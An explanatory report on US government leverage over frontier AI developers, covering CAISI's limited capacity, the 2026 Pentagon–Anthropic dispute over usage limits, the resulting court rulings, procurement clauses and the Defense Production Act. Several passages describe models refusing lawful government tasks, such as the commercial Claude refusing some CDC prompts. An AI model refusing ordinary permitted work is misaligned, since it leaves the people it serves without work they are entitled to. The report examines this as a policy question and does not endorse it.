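# US Government Leverage over Private Frontier AI Developers

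## What is leverage over an AI developer, and has Washington lost it?

A few private American companies, known as frontier developers or labs, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) lead, with Meta, xAI and a few others behind them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Frontier developers answer to private shareholders, and no federal statute requires them to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

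Leverage over a developer is the ability to make it do something it would not otherwise have done, by law, threat, payment or control of something it needs. It can affect the pace of development (how fast capabilities advance) or its direction (what the company builds, with which safeguards, for whom and for which uses). A measure can affect direction without much effect on pace. For example, an order that keeps a model from the public for three weeks does little to slow development if the company spends those weeks using the model to build the next one.

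A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable in existence at the time. The liberal Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this makes the term "a moving relative benchmark", which is awkward to write into law. Several laws and bills therefore set a fixed threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs) of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to reach it. But a model's abilities can improve without a matching increase in training compute.

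Several parts of government can influence these companies. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order. The Commerce Department runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security and tests models through a small office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Pentagon buys AI and can declare a supplier a security risk. Congress passes laws and sets budgets, states pass their own laws, and courts can block actions by any of the others.

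### Four gaps between the labs and the state

Many people in and out of government think that real authority over AI has shifted to the companies. They argue that the companies have the information, the experts and the money, and that the law requires little of them.

The companies learn what a model can do before officials do, and competition gives them reasons to keep it to themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes briefings to policymakers as infrequent and "high-level and sanitized". Its best example is from spring 2026, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, even though the model was markedly capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Companies are also disclosing less to the public. United Nations University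 notes that industry produced over 90 percent of notable models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing dataset sizes, parameter counts and training times for several of their largest systems. Outsiders would need those figures to check whether a model crosses a compute threshold.

Access to Mythos was uneven across the government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes reports by early June that the National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Shortly before that, another part of the government had still been waiting to see it.

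Few new AI PhDs go into government, though the share is higher than an often-repeated figure suggests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 1.96 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put it at less than 1 percent, which was true in 2021, when the share was 0.7 percent. Of the 2024 graduates, 288 went to industry and 145 to academia, which leaves about nine for government, some of whom may work in Canada. First jobs are a crude measure of government expertise, since agencies also hire people in mid-career and borrow staff from each other.

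Federal expertise on frontier models ought to sit in CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its mandate toward national security risks and foreign models. Its staff develop tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, run them on new models, and advise the rest of government. Developers provide their models under voluntary agreements, and CAISI cannot compel them to do so.

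The office changed its name again after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its leadership has been less stable than its mission. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, the head of NIST was still filling in, and the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Outsiders who relied on those reports to check a developer's account of its own model can no longer do so.

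IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at about $15 million a year, which combines a $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 with part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. ABC News counts only the appropriation and calls it about one-eighth of what Britain gives its equivalent. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's own AI Action Plan asks of it, and $26 million for a minimal version that runs basic tests. IFP assumes an all-in cost of roughly $350,000 per technical employee, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computers.

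IFP wants the center to grow, so its estimate deserves some caution. But Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gives a higher figure. He thinks the center likely needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. The British budget, at $80 million, is in the same range. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos came out.

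The gap in research spending is far wider. OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. The *Financial Times*, cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), also put the 2025 figure above $19 billion. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's 2025 total was almost seven times the $2.8 billion that the White House requested for AI research across all participating agencies in fiscal 2026. The federal figure is from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual budget report of the program that coordinates federal computing research.

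NITRD separates "core" AI research from projects that use AI but have another main purpose. The core budget was $2.24 billion in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $2.36 billion in 2025. The request for 2026 was $1.83 billion, which Congress need not follow.

These sums aren't directly comparable. More than half of OpenAI's total, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, which supplies it with infrastructure, while the federal money also covers medicine, energy and farming. A regulator also doesn't need to match the budget of the industry it regulates. The federal agency that crash-tests cars spends less than carmakers spend on designing them. The research figures are more relevant to who decides what gets built. The federal budget report describes government AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", and that seems about right, since the companies set the direction and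 the agencies fill in the gaps.

The last gap is that, as of early December 2026, no federal statute specifies what a frontier developer must test, disclose or withhold, although bills are pending and some states have their own rules. Years of bipartisan effort in Congress have not produced a comprehensive AI safety law, according to Axios. In September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Even CAISI has no basis in statute. In June a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to give it one, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The AI Action Plan, which assigns the center its work, is not binding.

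The companies have been drafting policy proposals of their own. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Anthropic published its own eight days later. OpenAI accepts in its blueprint that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules". In a line-by-line commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) replies that policymakers who merely ratify companies' proposals would not live up to that principle, and that they need the capacity to develop policy themselves.

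### When the state owned the work

Washington had none of these problems with the atomic bomb because the work took place in its own laboratories, so officials did not have to ask what was going on there. The Army ran the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, paid for its laboratories and plants, and hired firms such as DuPont to build and operate government-owned facilities. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and made weapon design information secret by default. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954, and even then they needed a licence.

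Washington's control over the early internet was looser. The Defense Department's research agency funded the ARPANET, which connected its first computers in 1969, and contractors built it to the agency's requirements. The National Science Foundation later paid for a national backbone network and for years restricted commercial traffic on it. This control depended on funding. Once the foundation retired its backbone in 1995 and private carriers took over, Washington had to govern the internet through statutes and regulators, as it does most industries.

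Frontier AI has developed in the opposite order. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Quartz, and the government came in later as a customer and tester that occasionally made threats. It must now use laws, contracts or threats to get what it once had through ownership. Its position is weaker than it was in 1946, but less unusual when compared with medicines or aircraft, where private firms build the products and the state still decides which ones reach the public. Those industries each have a statute and a well-staffed agency to apply it, which AI lacks.

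### Lost power or unused power?

Others argue that Washington never lost its leverage, because the federal government always had strong powers over AI companies and chose not to use them. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told Axios that the rest of the world had passed privacy rules, updated its antitrust laws and required transparency from technology companies, but that the United States "didn't do any of it."

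Considerable evidence supports this view. The Cairo Review lists tools officials could use without any new law: purchasing power, export controls, security classification, and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president put government orders first and demand information from industry. Biden used that act in 2023 to make developers report safety-test results, a requirement Trump chose to drop. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law, which few people had associated with AI releases, to force two Anthropic models off the public market within days.

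The shortage of money is also a choice. IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter. The White House requested $181.4 billion for all federal research and development in fiscal 2026, about 1.5 percent of it for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). In July the government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in the scientific research it backs (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026), but it has so far found about $15 million for the office that examines AI.

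Choice is a weaker explanation for the gaps in information and expertise, or at least those gaps take longer to close once somebody decides to close them. A president can sign an order in an afternoon, but assembling a team of evaluators takes longer. According to Khan, the government has classified intelligence, specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing facilities that no company can copy. It currently lacks the other things it needs to evaluate a frontier model, which are access to the model, up-to-date methods and people with the developers' skills. Khan thinks it could acquire these, but adds that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use its own assets do not yet exist in usable form.

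Powers without that groundwork tend to produce blunt decisions. The June export order followed a warning about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but government and industry had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a scale might have made the order unnecessary. In the Cairo Review's reading, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision, and nobody could say who had the authority to make it. So Washington probably kept its powers but never built the means to use them precisely.

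### A test in five questions

Arguments about leverage often confuse legal powers, threats and results. Asking five questions about each tool that officials have tried or proposed keeps the three distinct.

1. Is there legal authority? A statute, contract or regulation has to cover the action well enough to survive in court. Companies sometimes obey without one, but then the leverage lasts only until somebody sues.
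2. Can officials see enough to use it? They need to know that a model exists, what it can do and whether the company has complied. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News found two months later that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.
3. Is the threat credible? Carrying it out may hurt the government as well, if its own agencies depend on the product or if the damage would help China. A company that expects officials to back down can wait.
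4. Did the company change course? The comparison is with what it would have done anyway. Anthropic decided for itself in April 2026 to keep Mythos from general release and offer it to selected organisations, so that restriction is no evidence of government leverage, however much officials may have liked it.
5. Did pace or direction change? A company can rewrite a contract, delay a launch or sign a pledge while its research carries on exactly as before.

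The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise and both sides have reasons to distort their accounts. A company may describe a forced decision as cooperation to stay on good terms with the White House, and officials may claim credit for something the company had already planned. The best evidence is usually a plan that was on record before the government stepped in and that the company then visibly departed from.

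### One president's leverage and the government's

A tool can do well on all five questions regardless of who controls it. The Center for American Progress argues that by the summer of 2026 Trump had taken control over the release of frontier models with no explicit authority from Congress and under standards that his administration would not publish. It worries that such control could let a president give one party's national committee early access to a new model and refuse the other, or hold up one company's release while clearing a rival in which his family had invested. The center offers these as hypotheticals, and it opposes this administration on most things. But these possibilities do follow from the arrangement, because without a published rule an outsider cannot tell a security decision from a favour.

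CAISI has been moving in the same direction. In October the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information. Critics told ABC News that political staff might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more standing and perhaps more money, which is plausible given its budget.

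When leverage rests on law, Congress or an agency publishes the standard in advance, officials give reasons when they apply it, a company that disagrees can go to court, and the rule outlasts the president who first used it. But a model can go from announcement to wide use in less time than an agency takes to write a regulation, which is the strongest practical argument for leaving some discretion with the White House. The Center for American Progress accepts part of that argument. It allows that the action against Anthropic's model may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

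## Does the government's buying power change what labs do?

An agency needs no special statute to decide what it will buy. It can write conditions into a contract, and a supplier that dislikes them can decline the contract. Since *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* in 1940, the Supreme Court has left the government wide freedom to choose its contractors. Officials therefore face few legal obstacles as long as they use buying power only to buy or to refuse to buy.

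Contract terms can affect more than the company that signs, because main contractors often have to pass them on to subcontractors. A clause that a department puts into every AI contract works much like a regulation for any company that wants the department's business. But a supplier will accept a condition only if the sale is still worthwhile. It can also make a separate version for the government and leave its other products unchanged. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that the Pentagon has used since March 2025.

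Developers restrict their models by training them to refuse certain tasks, running software to detect misuse, and making customers agree to a usage policy. A new contract can change the usage policy immediately, while changing what a model refuses usually takes more training. The biggest test of federal buying power so far, the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, began over the usage policy.

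### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI had awards with the same ceiling. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding.

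That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which meant Anthropic was now asking for an exception to department policy.

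Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring a supply-chain risk implies that Claude endangers the military, while using the Act implies that the military can't do without it.

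Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designations on March 3.

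The talks continued despite the designation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, had written the four-page memo that justified the designation and called the company a "hostile party". On March 4 he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

### The case against a vendor's veto

The Pentagon argued that no private company should be able to veto military decisions. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and elected officials and their appointees decide what to do within those limits. A company that adds its own limits takes some of that authority without answering to voters.

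*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the view of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Thayer argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on, because a commander has to know beforehand that a tool will work.

Michael recalled that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the later appeal ruling, media reports in the record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested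 that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

The Pentagon's complaint that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions is a good argument for buying from somebody else. Few people would want an aircraft manufacturer to approve bombing targets, but manufacturers do tell the air force what a plane can safely do. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely a similar warning about what its technology could safely do. Its objection to surveillance rested more on a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, so the Pentagon's complaint has more force there. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so any veto would have ended with the contract.

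### What a supply-chain designation can bar

Hegseth went beyond ending the contract by using two statutes that let officials exclude a supplier whose products might compromise government systems. Differences between the statutes later decided the lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
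| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it can bar | Supplying national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
| Notice | To Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond; officials can delay it in an emergency |
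| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law lets the Pentagon tell a contractor what software to use in its work for other customers. The part of the ban that stopped civilian agencies from buying Claude rested on Trump's post, not on Hegseth's two designations.

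### Why the ban threatened more than the contract was worth

Anthropic can afford to lose the government as a customer. Its Pentagon award was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue it reported when it announced a funding round in February 2026. It had also agreed in August 2025 to offer Claude to all three branches of government for a nominal $1.

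Hegseth's post threatened Anthropic's other customers and its suppliers. Amazon and Google provide much of the computing power that Anthropic runs on, sell Claude through their cloud services, and hold Pentagon contracts. Read literally, the post would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be twenty times what Anthropic's Pentagon contract could pay in a year. The government offered no evidence against Anthropic's estimate.

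Customers reacted before any court ruled. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work had nothing to do with weapons.

Anthropic gave in to neither the ban on commercial dealings nor the designations. The ban was the stronger economic threat, but the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported it. The government did cite a statute for the designations, but they covered much less of Anthropic's business.

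A narrow exclusion can still affect more than the work it covers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Dropping them may be simpler than working out which employees use Claude on Pentagon jobs.

### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 law. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 against Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

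The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

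At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's (2026) coverage for the news service MLex.

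#### The California judgment

Lin gave her final judgment on August 27, and Anthropic won on nearly everything. The holding on retaliation is the most important one for other companies. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same anyway.

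Lin found that Anthropic met the test and that the government had no adequate answer. In his post, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had also worked with the same two restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk.

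Courts normally allow the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this looser standard did not apply, because giving third parties orders about their private dealings takes sovereign power, which customers don't have. She added that Anthropic would have won under the looser standard too.

On due process, she held that the measures damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. Notice would have mattered because Michael's memo rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and the undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once it is installed on Pentagon systems.

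Lin also held that the designation violated the statute. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. But Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

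#### The Washington judgment

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority held that this was enough to count as a risk of manipulation, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Anthropic cannot alter models once they are installed, but that did not help its case, because the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each of those in training.

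Katsas rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He also held that the lack of early notice did no harm, since Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

The two rulings on the statutes are compatible, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts' views of the motive are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because Lin was also judging the two social media posts, with their insults and boycott, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from Pentagon work.

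The majority's reading seems to have no obvious limit. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and keeps releasing new versions, so the same definition could cover any of them. Officials would still have to find that no milder measure was available, but the court let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining particular uses. Henderson warned in her dissent that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own record shows what threats it had in mind.

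On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

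The government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Further appeals could take years. In the meantime, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon work, including contractors' work, and Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business.

Even that exclusion may have been incomplete. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and according to news reports that Lin cited, it first used Mythos in April, when the designation was already in force.

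### What the rivals signed

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic, accepting use for all lawful purposes. The contract language it published also bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. These terms resemble Anthropic's two limits, but the weapons clause depends partly on policies the Pentagon can rewrite. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

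xAI had already accepted all lawful uses on classified systems in February. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to any lawful government purpose.

The Pentagon got its clause from Anthropic's main competitors, but it is less clear how much the Pentagon changed their positions. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, they gave up little by accepting the clause. OpenAI's additions suggest that it did share some of the concerns and settled for weaker protection.

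The clearest change came from Anthropic, which gave up most of its military restrictions during ordinary bargaining, before anyone threatened it. It kept the last two despite the threats that followed. Buying power seems to have worked best on the terms the company cared about least, as one would expect when a sale makes up such a small part of its revenue.

There is no sign that the dispute slowed Anthropic's research. It announced Mythos on April 7, less than six weeks after the ban. But Lin had issued the injunction by then, so this is poor evidence of what a full boycott would have done, especially one that cut off Anthropic's cloud suppliers.

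### Civilian buyers and "woke AI"

Civilian agencies have tried to influence how models behave, as well as how customers may use them. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their purchasing policies by March 2026.

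The order's requirements are milder than its title suggests. A vendor can satisfy much of the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. The budget office asks for such documents and a way for users to report bad outputs. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a minimum score for models.

There is little evidence that the order changed any model. OpenAI published tests of political bias in October 2025 and Anthropic did so in November, both after the order. But in February 2025, OpenAI's published rules already barred its models from pushing an agenda, and Anthropic had worked on even-handedness before that. The order may have encouraged the companies to measure and publish what they were already doing.

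The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed a stronger clause in March 2026, a week after the Anthropic ban. It would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and bar the system from refusing work because of the vendor's policies. The clause would affect how models are trained as well as usage policies, since many refusals come from training. But a developer could comply by building a separate version for the government, without changing the public model.

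The court record includes one case in which a civilian agency got a developer to change what the agency could do with a model, without a threat or special clause. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic heard about the problem, it worked with the government and its partners so that the agency could use the model for its work.

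## Can the government compel or take over a lab?

A supplier can normally turn down a sale, which is why Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms. The Defense Production Act (DPA) limits that freedom. Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the DPA against Anthropic but chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no court had to decide whether the government can use the act to compel an AI company.

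### What the act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title I, the coercive part, lets the president make a company accept a contract and perform it ahead of other work, if he considers the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include a cloud provider's computing capacity. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, which is too small to matter much to a frontier developer. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a developer could not ignore that order.

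According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get it without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The statute ties that finding to controls on a material's "general distribution" in the marketplace, so an order to one lab may not need it.

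Title III of the Defense Production Act provides money through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Congress has put at least $13.1 billion into the act since fiscal 2020, most of it for the pandemic. The money has lately gone to energy, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for 13 coal plants. One presidential finding behind these awards lists transformers and transmission lines, both of which AI data centres need, as essential to national defence.

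But the purchases and subsidies are too small to sway a frontier developer. Spending more than $50 million on one industrial shortfall normally requires an act of Congress, though the president can waive that rule in an emergency. OpenAI spent about $50 million a day on research and development in 2025.

Title VII lets the government demand records and testimony, and the Biden administration based its 2023 reporting rule for AI developers on this power. Title VII also gives competitors antitrust protection when they make joint plans, so frontier developers could agree to adopt the same safety tests or to delay a risky release together. The president first has to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Trump made a finding in those words for munitions and supply chains on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act,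 citing limited capacity, supply chains*. A similar finding for AI would be easy to write, but companies could still decline to join an agreement.

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for using the act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. If that definition covers pipelines and coal plants, a president could easily argue that it covers frontier AI too.

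### An act that keeps expiring

Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. A defence law then extended the act to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

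The DPA's next expiry date appears to be December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the expiry to that date. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the stopgap budget law that cleared the House on September 1 has a division with the same title. The president signed the law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The administration was still awarding DPA money in October, so the act is probably in force in early December, with about a week to run.

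During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place orders under contracts that already carry a priority rating. The power to demand information also lapses, but the provisions on voluntary agreements and foreign investment do not expire.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031. The bill would limit Title I's priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president could still use these orders by declaring a national emergency himself. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August.

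### Could it have forced Anthropic to comply?

Hegseth demanded that Claude be supplied without restrictions. Meeting that demand might have meant selling an existing model, giving up contract terms, or retraining the model, and the legal case for compelling each is different.

The government could probably use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic sell it an existing model. The act covers services as well as goods, Title I lets the president require a company to accept an order, and the Pentagon was already using Claude Gov. Anthropic could argue that priority orders exist to put the government ahead of other customers, and that the Pentagon wasn't waiting behind any. But Anthropic was willing to keep selling Claude with its two limits in place, so forcing a sale alone would have gained the Pentagon almost nothing.

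**Dropping contract terms.** The actual dispute was over whether Anthropic had to drop contract terms, and the law on that is less clear. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that both prohibitions qualify because its military policy had always contained them.

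The government could reply that the phrase covers price and delivery, not how the buyer uses the product, and that Anthropic's terms look negotiable because it had already given up most of its other restrictions in negotiations. Commerce could also rewrite the rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically, so an order to drop it would have required no work from the company's engineers. A judge might accept such an order more readily than an order to build something.

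Anthropic's position is strongest against an order to retrain the model. The Commerce rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a Claude without its trained refusals would be a new product. The government would cite the act's definition of services, which includes "any effort" needed to develop a critical technology item. It could also argue that Anthropic already makes special models for national security customers, so custom training is part of its business.

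There is no good precedent. Trump invoked the Defense Production Act in 2020 to have General Motors make ventilators, which it had never sold, but the company had already agreed to build them with a partner.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, points out that the government cannot precisely specify the result it wants from training. It is easy to check whether a company has delivered a thousand ventilators, but if the government ordered an equally capable model that never refuses a lawful request, both sides would argue over whether the company had complied.

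Anthropic could also argue that a model's values are the company's own expression, which the First Amendment bars the government from dictating. The government would answer that it is buying a tool. The Supreme Court has protected social media companies' choices about what to display, but it has not decided whether the same protection covers how a developer trains a model.

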